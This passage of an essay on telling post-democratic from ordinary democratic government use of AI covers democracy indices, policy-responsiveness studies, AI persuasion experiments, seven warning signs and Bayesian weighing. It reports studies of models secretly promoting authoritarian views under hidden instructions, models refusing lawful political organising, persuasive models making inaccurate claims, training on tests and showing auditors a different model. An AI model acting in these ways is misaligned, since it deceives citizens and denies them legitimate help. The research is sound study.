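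The designers themselves point out the most serious gap for detecting elite rule. Under state capacity, they measure whether AI is developing faster than governments can regulate it, but not whether governments are using AI inside the executive branch, so a president could put an obedient model in every federal office without changing the country's score. They cite O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and others on this risk, and say they would like to include it later.

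The AI Power Disparity Index would measure something different. It is still only a proposal, with no scores. Where V-Dem and CORDA rate countries, its designers want to rate relationships between four groups: technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They start from Robert Dahl's 1957 definition, in which A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. For each pair of groups, experts would judge

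- what resources A has, and how A can use them on B
- which parts of B's behaviour A can affect, and by how much
- what it costs A to use this power, and what it costs B to comply

The experts would answer in several anonymous rounds, seeing a summary of the others' views after each, until their answers settled.

A tool like this could record that the American housing department, in using SweetREX, depended on Google's model and could not inspect its training. No democracy index currently does that. The tool would help assess revocability, since refusing a supplier is about as hard for a government as taking its power back. It would not show whether citizens influence policy. The proposal groups the general public with campaigning organisations, and a well-funded organisation with good lawyers may have plenty of power over a technology company when ordinary voters have none.

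### Whose wishes does policy follow?

Researchers can compare what people wanted with what the government did, instead of asking experts about influence. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page did this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 poll questions put to Americans between 1981 and 2002 about possible changes in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of income. They also recorded the positions of major interest groups and whether the government made the change within four years.

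Support among middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well on its own, but it predicted almost nothing once Gilens and Page took account of the views of affluent Americans and interest groups. Affluent support still predicted policy strongly. The government adopted about 18 per cent of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45 per cent of those that four in five favoured. Newspapers reported the study as showing that America had become an oligarchy.

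An invented example shows why this is hard to establish. Suppose the elite and the public agree on 90 of 100 questions and disagree on the other ten, and the government always does what at least one of them wants.

| What the government does in a dispute | Public wins among the 90 agreed questions | Public wins among the ten disputes | How often the public gets its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the elite | 90 | 0 | 90% |
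| Tosses a coin | 90 | About 5 | About 95% |
| Always follows the public | 90 | 10 | 100% |

The first government ignores the public, yet the public gets what it wants nine times out of ten. A journalist who checked the government's record against the polls would probably call it responsive. The three governments differ only in the ten disputes, which an observer could easily miss. If she picked 20 of the 100 questions at random, she would expect to find two disputes, and about one time in ten she would find none.

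The real figures resemble the invented ones. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same 1,779 questions and found that most rich and most middle-income people agreed on 1,594 of them, nearly 90 per cent. On the remaining 185, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent, which is much closer to the coin toss than to elite control. Omar Bashir argued separately that when two groups' opinions are as closely correlated as these, Gilens and Page's method can make the middle group look powerless even if it has influence.

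Their defenders reply that in many of the 185 disputes behind the 53 per cent figure, the two groups barely disagreed, with, say, 54 per cent of the rich in favour and 46 per cent of the middle. In his 2012 book *Affluence and Influence*, Gilens had looked only at questions on which the groups were at least ten points apart, and found that policy followed the affluent and had almost no connection with what the middle wanted. Counting wins is also misleading because governments leave most things as they are, so a group that opposes a change usually "wins" whether or not it had any influence.

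The American evidence probably shows that richer people have more influence, but not that everyone else has none. The European findings are similar. Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer found that German policy followed the preferences of the better-off, and Wouter Schakel found the same in the Netherlands and Ruben Mathisen in Norway. Campaign money can't be the whole explanation, since these countries have much less of it than the United States. *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compares many European countries and reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

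These studies also give a baseline, because policy already leaned towards the affluent decades before governments used language models. To attribute any of that lean to AI, a future study would have to find that it had grown, and had grown more where governments had handed more work to AI.

Peter Enns has asked whether this matters if the middle class mostly gets what it wants anyway. It matters because the public in the first row of the table has no way to keep its 90 wins if the elite changes its mind. Suppose the elite favoured good state schools because its companies needed educated workers, and stops favouring them when AI does the work. If the elite changed its mind on 30 of the 90 questions, the public would win 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, even though it had no influence to lose. Kulveit and colleagues expect roughly this. A study of policy outcomes would eventually show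 the drop, but Gilens and Page allowed four years for each decision, and by then workers might also have lost the power to strike.

There are two further reasons not to rely on this method to detect elite rule through AI. First, the "affluent" in Gilens and Page are not an elite in Crouch's sense. A household at the 90th percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012, which is closer to the combined pay of two senior teachers than to that of a bank's chief executive. Second, heads of AI companies are too few to appear in an opinion poll, and on some subjects they may disagree with affluent people as much as with people on lower incomes.

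The method also covers only issues that pollsters ask about. No pollster asks whether benefits should go to everyone a model scores above 60 or only to those above 70. If an elite exercises power by keeping a subject off the agenda, or by choosing model settings that nobody has heard of, there will be no survey question to compare with the policy outcome.

### When the public comes to agree

All of this assumes that people form their opinions independently of the elite. If the elite in the earlier example persuaded most of the public to change sides on the ten disputes, the government that always follows the elite would also give the public its way on all 100 questions. Its record would be identical to that of a perfectly responsive government. The political theorist Steven Lukes argued in 1974 that shaping what people want is the most effective kind of power, because the powerful then never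 have to overrule them.

It is also hard to tell apart from ordinary politics. Parties, unions and churches have always tried to change people's minds, and a democracy where nobody could do that would be a poor one. The change is worrying if one side controls the means of persuasion and the other can't answer, or if people don't know who is talking to them. How worrying it is depends partly on how well AI persuades.

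The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They asked 76,977 British adults how far they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. One of 19 AI models then tried to move them towards one side, in a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Afterwards the participants rated the statement again, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had not had the conversation.

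The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had disagreed at the start by 26.1. A month after talking to GPT-4o, one of the models, people kept 36 to 42 per cent of the original change, which would be three or four points.

Many of the 185 disputes between rich and middle-income Americans were close, so a shift of that size in average opinion can change which side has the majority, even though it won't turn a socialist into a conservative. Persuasion would most easily remove the disputes that an observer needs in order to tell who has influence.

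Facts, or what looked like facts, made the models much more persuasive than personalization, the method many had feared. Telling a model about the participant's views and background added less than half a point on average. Models told to use information and evidence persuaded people more than models told to tell stories or appeal to moral values, and people moved further when the model made more checkable claims. One technique had the model write at least twelve possible replies at each turn, while a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the reply most likely to change the person's mind.

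AI tended to be less accurate when it was more persuasive. In fact-checking, 81 per cent of all claims were rated accurate, but the figure for one version of GPT-4o fell from 78 to 62 per cent when the researchers told it to rely on information. In the most persuasive combinations, 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have made the AI more persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing. A fact-checker could therefore catch some of this activity, but an elite might lose very little persuasive power if its AI used only true, one-sided facts.

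More recent work suggests that AI can be more persuasive than these figures indicate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the earlier large studies tested nothing newer than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, both long out of date, and did not compare the models directly with human campaigning. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than expert humans in text conversations. Opinions on a scale are also easy to change, so it matters that in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) conversations with AI had sizable effects on what people did, and not only on their attitudes to a petition and the organisation behind it.

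There are good reasons to doubt that the effects would be the same outside the experiments. The participants were paid to take part, and the Oxford Internet Institute, where some of the researchers work, cautions that people may not be willing to hold long, effortful conversations about politics. Both sides can also use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, publicly downloadable model to be at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so an opposition party with a modest budget could use such a model too. If both sides argue equally well, voters may end up better informed but with roughly the same views as before.

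That protection depends on people hearing both sides. Suppose one company's assistant answers questions for half the country. People who use it for help with a tax form or a school essay also ask it about the news, and its answers could lean slightly towards the company's view of AI regulation for years. The company could influence them this way without engaging them in a nine-minute political debate, and the opposition's model, however persuasive, would reach far fewer people.

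An opinion poll would count support produced by an AI assistant as ordinary public support. To measure how much the assistant had produced, researchers would need a control group of similar people who had not talked to it, as Hackenburg and colleagues had. They could recruit one today, since plenty of people still don't use AI for news or use a rival company's model, and they could ask the same people the same questions every year. This will become harder as more people come to depend on a few assistants. Once almost everyone has used the same assistant since childhood, there will be no control group left, and even the assistant's owners may not know what the public would have thought without it.

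## Which signs would distinguish post-democratic from ordinary democratic uses of AI?

Democracy indices score whole countries, and none yet records whose instructions a government's AI follows. An observer can learn more by examining a single system, such as a model that drafts benefits rules, and asking whether citizens can still influence, contest and reverse what the government does with it. She needs to know beforehand which findings would count as evidence.

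### The rule of evidence

A finding helps distinguish post-democratic from ordinary democratic uses of AI only if it is more probable in one case than in the other. In the post-democratic case, a small elite uses an AI system to make decisions that citizens can't contest or reverse, while democratic institutions keep working. In the ordinary case, a democratic government uses the system under the usual controls. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the finding in the post-democratic case divided by its probability in the ordinary case. A ratio of 3 favours post-democracy, a ratio of one third favours democracy equally strongly, and a ratio of 1 favours neither.

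By this rule, heavy use of AI is weak evidence that a government is post-democratic. If 95 per cent of post-democratic governments and 90 per cent of ordinary democracies would use AI to draft rules, the ratio is only about 1.06. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) points out that AI agents can already write legislation and constitutions. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil passed an ordinance on water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it, but the councillors could still read the text before they voted and repeal it afterwards.

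A sign is of little use if it only distinguishes an elite-run state from a model democracy, because many real democracies buy computer systems badly, keep secrets out of habit and take years over appeals. Governments also learn what observers look for. An elite that wants to look democratic will copy any democratic feature it can adopt without losing anything, and the ratio for that feature then moves towards 1. The most useful signs are hard to fake, ideally because faking them would require a government to give up some control.

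### Features that democracies and autocracies share

Researchers have identified features that make AI systems useful to authoritarian rulers, but many of these don't distinguish post-democratic uses from ordinary democratic ones. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) lists four: massive data collection, opaque models, automated decisions and no human in the loop. A democratic tax office that screens millions of returns for errors could easily have all four.

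Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six real systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*. They used audits, contracts, leaks and news reports to follow each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current state.

| System | Where | What it is for | One thing the researchers noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety | United States | Reading car number plates | Police must record a reason for each search but often enter a vague one |
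| Facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects in public places | Police operators have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
| Lavender | Gaza, by the Israeli military | Identifying suspected militants | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking each target |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Monitoring residents | It combines medical, location and utility data, and police use it to detain Uyghurs |
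| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by face | By 2022 police had used it to detain 141 people for joining protests |

Widely shared data, gaps in the law and unenforced safeguards turned up in democracies and autocracies alike, although Sania and colleagues had expected the features to vary clearly with the type of regime. Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, still noticed a rough pattern, in which control of information and pre-protest arrests appeared in the Chinese and Russian systems, while "symbolic safeguards" were more of a concern in the American and Israeli ones. A symbolic safeguard is a procedure that exists but doesn't constrain anyone, which makes it the closest thing in the study to post-democracy.

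The study can't supply likelihood ratios, because six systems, chosen partly for the public information available about them, don't show how common a feature is across all government AI. The researchers also looked only for features that help authoritarian practices and left those that restrain them for later work. Information was uneven too. Surprisingly, they could learn more about the technical make-up of the Xinjiang platform than about Flock's. And an autocracy like China is not a post-democracy, because it never had the competitive elections that a post-democracy keeps.

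What people can do when a system goes wrong may distinguish governments better than the system's technical features do. Amsterdam formally dismantled SlimmeCheck after audits found bias. The Israeli military has reportedly stopped using Lavender, though nobody has confirmed this. The other four systems are expanding.

### Where the seven signs come from

The seven signs below all concern who can control or correct an AI system. Forethought and O'Keefe and colleagues published several of the underlying ideas as ways to prevent coups or lawless government. Treating a missing safeguard as evidence of post-democracy is an inference in every case, and most of the measures are also inferences.

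| Sign | Published basis | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change the system's instructions, and whether they are public | Forethought wants people to see the rules of any AI they deal with | Counting who can change them |
| Whether law and court orders override a leader's commands | Forethought; O'Keefe and colleagues | Varying the rank of whoever gives the order |
| Whether the system treats requests for and against the government alike | Forethought rules out partisan use | Comparing the government's version of a model with the ordinary one |
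| Whether parliament, courts and opposition have comparable AI | Forethought; O'Keefe and colleagues | Setting both sides the same task |
| Whether officials can refuse and report | Forethought and O'Keefe and colleagues on whistleblowers; Sania and colleagues on symbolic safeguards | Planting errors for officials to catch |
| Whether appeals and lost votes change outcomes in time | O'Keefe and colleagues ask how to keep injunctions effective | The rest |
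| Whether a successor could take over, reconfigure or replace the system | None directly | All of it, from the condition that voters' representatives can take delegated power back |

### The system's instructions

Knowing which model a government uses helps little without knowing the model's standing instructions. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, gave 17 models from the United States, Europe, China and Russia a hidden instruction to secretly promote authoritarian views. Fifteen then agreed more with authoritarian statements, and most switched from disagreeing to agreeing. Only Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Russian model, YandexGPT 5 Lite, resisted. Without the hidden instruction, a model's country of origin didn't predict how authoritarian its answers were. Developers have since released newer models, but any government can still write its own instructions for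 them.

An observer could count how many people must approve a change to an AI system's instructions, and check whether the government publishes them with a dated log of who changed what. An ordinary democracy would probably publish most of the instructions, show the rest to a parliamentary committee and name the official responsible. In a post-democratic government, a minister's adviser or a supplier might be able to change the instructions without anyone else's approval, and people outside the government would not hear of it.

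A sudden move to secrecy is more suspicious than secrecy itself, which often has an innocent explanation. A tax office that published its fraud thresholds would help fraudsters, and Forethought accepts that the public should see only redacted instructions for military systems. But if a benefits office published its AI system's instructions for three years and stopped two months before an election, preventing fraud would not be a good reason for the change.

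A government could fake this sign by publishing one set of rules for its AI and using another. Einwiller and colleagues mention a related trick, in which a company gives a harmless model to people who look like auditors and a different one to everyone else, though they see no evidence that anybody does this. The published rules could also be the real ones but too vague to show how the system behaves. Forethought warns against training AI to follow whatever the author of its rules intended, because the author may have intentions that no other reader could find in the text. For example, any reader would accept the rule "Give priority to serious cases", but the system might have learned that serious cases are the ones involving the minister's critics.

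### Law above the leader

*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others that advanced AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. Human agents already have this legal duty. Without it, an employer could profit from an agent's crimes and leave other people with the damage.

An observer could use simulated conflicts to test whether an AI system follows the law regardless of who tells it not to. In one, a court has ordered a ministry to restore 10,000 stopped payments, and a junior official tells the system to keep them stopped. The observer would then repeat the test with a minister and with the head of government giving the instruction. In an ordinary democracy, rank should make no difference where the law is clear. A system that obeys the court against a junior official but not against the head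 of government is much more worrying than one that makes the same number of mistakes at random. Courts can also provide evidence from real cases by recording how many hours a ministry took to comply.

A sensible designer would not make AI obey judges blindly because, as Forethought points out, judges could stage a coup if powerful AI deferred to a court in everything. Human soldiers would ignore a supreme court that suddenly claimed the powers of parliament and president, and AI systems probably should too. A democratic government's AI may therefore sometimes question a strange ruling, and it may also get the law wrong in unclear cases.

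There are at least two ways to stage a good result. One is to train the system on the test. Andrew Hall, a political scientist, built an evaluation of how models respond to authoritarian requests, and his newsletter, Free Systems, reported that Anthropic had started using it to train and evaluate Claude. Hall now wants to add more scenarios and keep them secret, so that models can't be trained on them before the test. He had also found that models which refused an authoritarian request often complied when he disguised it. The other way, which requires no technical skill, is for the leader to choose the judges. No court will then order anything he dislikes, and the system can obey every ruling.

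### Requests for and against the government

If a government offers citizens an AI assistant, an observer could send it pairs of requests that differ only in which side they help, such as one for a leaflet supporting a pension reform and one for a leaflet opposing it, and compare the answers. Nobody seems to have published such a test of a government's own assistant, but researchers have run similar ones on commercial models.

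*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models responded to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The requests varied in where they were set, whether they supported the government, and whether they involved organising other people. The four main Chinese-developed models refused 86 per cent of the requests set in China, but only 24 per cent of otherwise identical requests set in a foreign democracy. One of them, Kimi, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, then refused when the researchers changed the names to Chinese cities. American models had a smaller gap of the same kind, 23 per cent against none.

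The Chinese models refused requests against the government 15 percentage points more often than requests for it, but they refused requests to organise people 27 points more often than requests to express an opinion. They refused more than half of the requests to organise in support of the government. A test that only compared requests for and against the government would have missed much of this. A government could pass such a test by having its assistant refuse to help anyone organise. That would look neutral but mainly hurt the opposition, because the government can mobilise its supporters through party offices and state television.

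It could also deflect requests instead of refusing them outright. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers deflected the request, for example by sending the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. An observer therefore has to judge whether each answer helped and test every language citizens use.

Unequal treatment can arise without anybody ordering it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) warns that companies and governments that build on commercial models may be inadvertently spreading restrictions on speech. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for satirical poems and protest flyers. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five repressive governments and 14 per cent of requests about five permissive ones, according to *An Export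 We Don't Want* by Suzor, a member of the Board. Suzor does not know why the rates differ, but thinks poor checking by the developers could explain many of the effects.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gives an even clearer example of bias without an obvious motive. It tested 24 models with requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others, and swapped the nationalities of the person asking and the person who would lose power. The models were slightly more willing to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side. American and Chinese models both leaned this way, although it is hard to see why an American company would want that.

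An observer can allow for such inherited bias by running the same pairs through the government's assistant and the ordinary commercial version of the same model. Any additional bias in the government's version comes from the government or its contractor. Martorell and colleagues also varied whether the user was a newcomer or already dominant, and if anything the models refused dominant users a little more often. A ministry's version that favoured people in power would depart from that pattern.

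A fair AI assistant doesn't prove that the government's other systems are fair. The model that selects people for tax audits matters more, and citizens can't test it by sending it requests. An observer would instead need to compare audit rates for donors to the opposition and donors to the governing party who have similar tax returns.

### Comparable AI for parliament, courts and opposition

Forethought wants companies to give the public access, wherever possible, to AI that excels at political strategy and general office work. If companies withhold it, Forethought wants auditors, journalists and legislators from several parties to have the same access as the head of state. It would share military and hacking abilities much less widely. O'Keefe and colleagues ask what tools would help courts keep up with an executive that uses AI. They add that judges often defer to officials because officials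 know more, a reason that would weaken if AI gave courts similar expertise.

Setting a minister's staff and an opposition party's researchers the same task would be a better way to compare their access to AI than listing their subscriptions, because two offices can have the same model but very different amounts of computing power and data. Each side could get a 400-page bill and a day to find its most expensive consequences, and independent experts could compare the results. In an ordinary democracy, the opposition would usually do somewhat worse but would have chosen its own tools, whereas in a post-democratic system, parliament might depend on an assistant that the executive supplies and configures.

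Greater use of AI by the executive than by the legislature, courts or opposition is a weak sign of post-democratic use at present. Opposition parties can buy models close to the best on the market, so a government would find it hard to keep its rivals ignorant even if it wanted to. The gap also has good innocent explanations. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that the executive has more work to use AI for and can act as one body, while members of Congress must first agree among themselves. Judges also have reason to be careful with a tool that may invent precedents. The sign would become much stronger if the best models were available only to the government.

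The easiest way to fake equal access to AI would be to give parliament the government's own model through accounts that the government can read. Both sides would have identical technology, but an opposition researcher who suspected that a minister could see her questions would stop asking the useful ones.

### Officials who can refuse and report

Human officials can stop an unlawful order or reveal it, and an obedient AI system would do neither. To find out whether the remaining officials can still do so, an inspector could plant 100 wrong recommendations among a ministry's real cases and count how many the staff reject. She would intercept the rest before they affected anyone. A year later, she could check what had happened to the careers of the people who rejected the most.

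In an ordinary democracy, staff would miss some errors in the AI's recommendations, because people get careless when checking a mostly reliable machine. But they would catch many, and doing so would not harm their careers. Where an elite controls the system, staff would let almost everything through, or those who objected would have ended up in worse jobs. A low rate of refusals in real cases is harder to interpret, because it may mean that officials are afraid or just that the recommendations were right.

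Whether officials can safely report abuses should be checked separately. Forethought recommends secure channels and protection from retaliation, and suggests that AI systems should alert outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether AI tools could let officials send information to Congress or an inspector general anonymously and without leaving a trace. An observer could count how many reports reached someone outside the ministry and how many led to an investigation. If a ministry receives no complaints in five years, either it is very well run or its staff are afraid to complain, and interviews with former staff should show which.

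This is probably the easiest of the seven signs to fake, since several governments have already done something close to it. The Israeli military says its analysts check each of Lavender's suggested targets against international law and internal rules, but the reporting that Sania and colleagues cite describes analysts who mostly checked whether the target was a man. American police officers must give a reason before they search Flock's records, but if many of them type something vague, nobody can audit the searches. The planted errors matter because both systems had a human in the loop and would have satisfied an observer who checked only for that.

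### Appeals and lost votes

After several Robodebt claimants won their appeals, the Australian government kept using the same unlawful method on everyone else. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites research by Kereopa-Yorke and others that attributes this to a missing layer between the policy and its daily operation. The scheme had no published criteria for testing decisions and no channel for reporting problems upwards. Van Toorn and Carney, the tribunal member who ruled against Robodebt, use the term "algorithmic grey holes" for such situations, where legal remedies exist but have little reach in practice.

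Two measures would help distinguish post-democratic from ordinary democratic uses of AI. The first is how long it takes to correct a decision compared with how long the decision takes to cause harm. If tenants lose their homes two months after a benefit stops and an appeal takes nine months, the appeal comes too late to prevent the loss. The second is the share of successful challenges after which the government changed the system for everybody. Observers can also check whether the system follows parliament's votes. If parliament rejects a higher threshold for a benefit, an observer can ask a month later to see the threshold the system is using.

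Courts are slow in healthy democracies too, and governments sometimes resist a general ruling because they think it is wrong, so delay alone has a likelihood ratio not far above 1. Repeatedly paying people who win their cases while leaving the system unchanged is stronger evidence of post-democratic use, although an ordinary democracy did this for years with Robodebt.

A high success rate in appeals may be a bad sign. If officials concede whenever a claimant finds a lawyer, the statistics look generous even though no senior court ever rules on the method. A general correction is much harder to fake, because the government has to change what happens to thousands of people. An elite could still accept losing on matters it doesn't care about, so cases where a company or a minister had a lot to lose deserve the most weight.

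### What a new government would inherit

A successor government needs to be able to run the system, change its instructions or do without it. Nobody can be sure of this until an incumbent loses, but a country could rehearse the handover. For one week before an election, a benefits office could work with a rival company's model, or with none, while members of the opposition watched. They would record how many staff could still do the work, who held the accounts and passwords, and whether the system stopped accepting the old minister's instructions when a new one took over.

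Even ordinary democracies can struggle to remove an AI system. The Pentagon needed months to remove Claude, and bad contracts have tied governments to suppliers for decades without any elite planning it. A system can also be hard to remove because nobody controls all of it. Sania and colleagues found that Flock's network is hard to regulate because police forces, businesses and residents' associations each run parts of it.

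In a post-democratic government, the control that the new minister lacked would belong to someone in particular, such as the former ruling party or a company director, who could refuse to hand it over. If the minister cannot change a system because the last prime minister's adviser has the password, that is much stronger evidence of post-democratic use than a missing manual would be.

Amsterdam's handling of SlimmeCheck shows what democratic use of AI can look like. City staff developed the system, tested it in a pilot, let outsiders evaluate it and disclosed the results. The city dropped it when it did worse in tests than the existing method, which was still available.

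A government could stage the rehearsal by choosing an easy office, or point to a contract clause that lets it leave at any time. An off-switch would not be conclusive either. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have one that works regardless of how the AI behaves, which makes sense for weapons but is not enough for a benefits system. A new minister who can only switch that system off has to choose between keeping her predecessor's decisions and stopping all payments.

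### Two governments with the same model

In two hypothetical countries, Norland and Sudland, the social ministries use the same commercial model to draft regulations. Both countries have competitive elections and open courts, but they differ on four of the signs.

| | Norland | Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Public, and two officials must approve any change | Secret, and the minister's adviser can change them alone |
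| Parliament's AI | Parliament buys its own | The ministry supplies it |
| Appeals | When a tribunal finds an error, the ministry corrects the rule for everybody within weeks | Claimants who appeal usually win after nine months, and the rule stays |
| Successor | The ministry's lawyers can still draft rules without the model | The ministry has dismissed most of its lawyers |

To save money, each minister's adviser now proposes a new instruction: where the law sets no deadline, choose the shortest one a court would accept. The next draft gives disabled claimants 10 days to send in medical records, down from 28 under earlier rules.

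In Norland the instruction appears in the public log. An opposition member asks about it and uses her own AI to estimate how many people will miss the deadline, and the minister has to defend the change or drop it. He may well defend it and win, which would leave claimants worse off, but the country would still be an ordinary democracy.

In Sudland the draft looks like any other. Parliament's assistant, which the same adviser configured, summarises the new deadline as routine. The members hold a proper debate, but not about the deadline, and approve the draft. Thousands of claimants lose their benefits, and the few who appeal win only their own cases. Two years later, a new minister who promised to restore the 28 days finds that she has hardly any lawyers to rewrite the rule and can't see why the model keeps setting the deadline at 10. A visitor comparing the two countries' draft regulations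 or parliamentary votes would have found no difference.

### How far the signs should change an observer's mind

Sudland might still be a badly run democracy. To weigh the evidence, suppose an observer starts by thinking that one in ten governments of this kind is post-democratic, which gives prior odds of 1 to 9. All the numbers here are invented.

She estimates that 60 per cent of post-democratic governments and 20 per cent of ordinary democracies would correct errors only for the people who appeal, a ratio of 3. For secret instructions, she estimates 80 and 40 per cent, a ratio of 2. For a parliament that depends on the ministry's AI, she estimates 60 and 50 per cent, a ratio of 1.2. She leaves out the missing lawyers because she thinks the same dismissals explain why the ministry handles appeals so badly, and she doesn't want to count them twice. Then she multiplies the odds by each ratio.

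| Evidence | Ratio | Odds of post-democracy | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Only people who appeal get a correction | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| Instructions are secret | 2 | 6 to 9 | 40% |
| Parliament depends on the ministry's AI | 1.2 | 7.2 to 9 | About 44% |

After three bad signs, Sudland is still slightly more likely to be an ordinary democracy than a post-democratic one.

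Even 44 per cent may be too high. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once she knows which kind of government she is looking at, one sign doesn't help her predict another. A weak law on public information could easily produce two of Sudland's signs, because people who can't see a system's instructions will rarely challenge the system as a whole. Suppose that among governments that correct errors only for people who appeal, 84 per cent of the post-democratic ones and 70 per cent of the ordinary ones also keep their systems' instructions secret. The ratio for secrecy then falls from 2 to 1.2, and the final probability falls to about 32 per cent.

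The starting estimate matters just as much. With the original ratios, an observer who began at even odds would end at 88 per cent, and one who began at odds of 1 to 99 would end at about 7 per cent. No data can settle the ratios yet, because there is no agreed list of post-democratic governments to compare with ordinary ones. Two people who disagree about Sudland can still find out whether they disagree about how common post-democracy is or about how badly an ordinary ministry handles appeals. The second question can be answered from the court records of real democracies.

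The same estimates make Norland look very safe, with about a 1.5 per cent probability of being post-democratic. They assume that only 20 per cent of post-democratic governments would publish their instructions. If 55 per cent of them published harmless instructions and used others, Norland's figure would rise to about 4 per cent. If they could also fake general corrections as often as real democracies make them, it would be 7.5 per cent, not far below her starting estimate of 10 per cent. Her confidence in Norland depends most on whether the instructions it publishes are the ones its model receives, which she has not checked.

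## Can outsiders check what a government's AI is built to do?

Checking whether a ministry's model receives the instructions the ministry publishes requires inspecting the system as it runs. Few people outside the executive can compel such an inspection. In the United States, what outsiders can learn depends mostly on their position.

| Who is asking | What they can usually get | What usually stops them |
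|---|---|---|
| Legislator | Testimony and documents, and secret briefings on some subjects | Few technical staff, and no subpoena without the majority's support |
| Judge | The record that an agency files when somebody sues | Nobody sues, or the government claims state secrets |
| Official auditor | Internal files and interviews with staff | The supplier holds the training data |
| Journalist | Public lists, information requests, leaks | Exemptions for secrets, internal drafts and trade secrets |
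| Citizen | Her own file and the reasons for a decision | She may not know that the agency used AI |

### What governments have to publish

The US inventory of federal AI uses leaves out the military and the intelligence agencies. OMB asks other agencies some useful questions, including who supplied each system, what data went into it and which demographic variables it uses. But it does not ask about the system's standing instructions, who can change them, or how the agency would manage without the supplier. An observer would therefore learn very little about most of the seven signs, even if an agency answered every question honestly.

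Agencies can also avoid some of the rules behind the list. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires them to stop using any high-impact system that doesn't meet minimum standards. But it exempts small pilots, and it lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement after finding in writing that it would increase risk overall or hinder critical work. Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver. Even for uses they keep off the public list, they must report how many requirements they have waived, so outsiders at least learn that such uses exist. But the memo creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it in court if the agency skipped a test.

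How much outsiders can learn depends partly on which uses count as high-impact. In August 2026 the government's personnel agency advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably doesn't, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Outsiders may therefore learn less about software that influences who becomes an official, which matters because officials might one day refuse an order. Uses can also disappear from AI inventories. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition software, appeared in its 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 one.

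The rules for buying AI also exempt national security systems, according to the law firm Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) presents the new rules as removing "burdensome agency reporting requirements" while helping agencies avoid relying on one supplier. Avoiding that reliance would make it easier for a successor to replace a system, but the reduced reporting makes it harder for anyone outside the agency to know what it has bought.

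An observer who wants to reconstruct how officials drafted a rule needs their prompts, which the agency may not have kept. In *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records*, Graham (August 2026) reported on new advice to agencies, the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. Under this guidance, prompts and outputs are likely to be records if the agency saves them and uses them for official business. A log that an employee keeps only for convenience is probably a personal file, and answers that stay on a supplier's platform may never count as received by the agency. If an official asks a chatbot for the shortest deadline a court would accept, types the answer into a draft and closes the window, the agency would still have the draft but might have no record of the question.

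Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The record describes how the tool works and what part people play in the decision. The government made the standard compulsory for central departments in 2024 through policy rather than statute, and departments can withhold material on national security and other sensitive subjects. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. More have appeared since, but an outsider still can't easily tell how many of a department's tools are missing from the records.

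Under the European Union's AI Act, a public body that uses a high-risk system, for instance to decide who gets benefits, must assess its effects on fundamental rights and register the use in an EU database. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions about them. The Act does not cover military or national security uses, and police and immigration authorities register in a section that the public can't see. Drafting regulations is not listed as a high-risk use, so a ministry could have a model write half its rules without registering it. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone these duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and systems that public authorities were already using have until August 2030. As a result, the Act gave outsiders little information about AI in most government offices in late 2026.

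### The double black box

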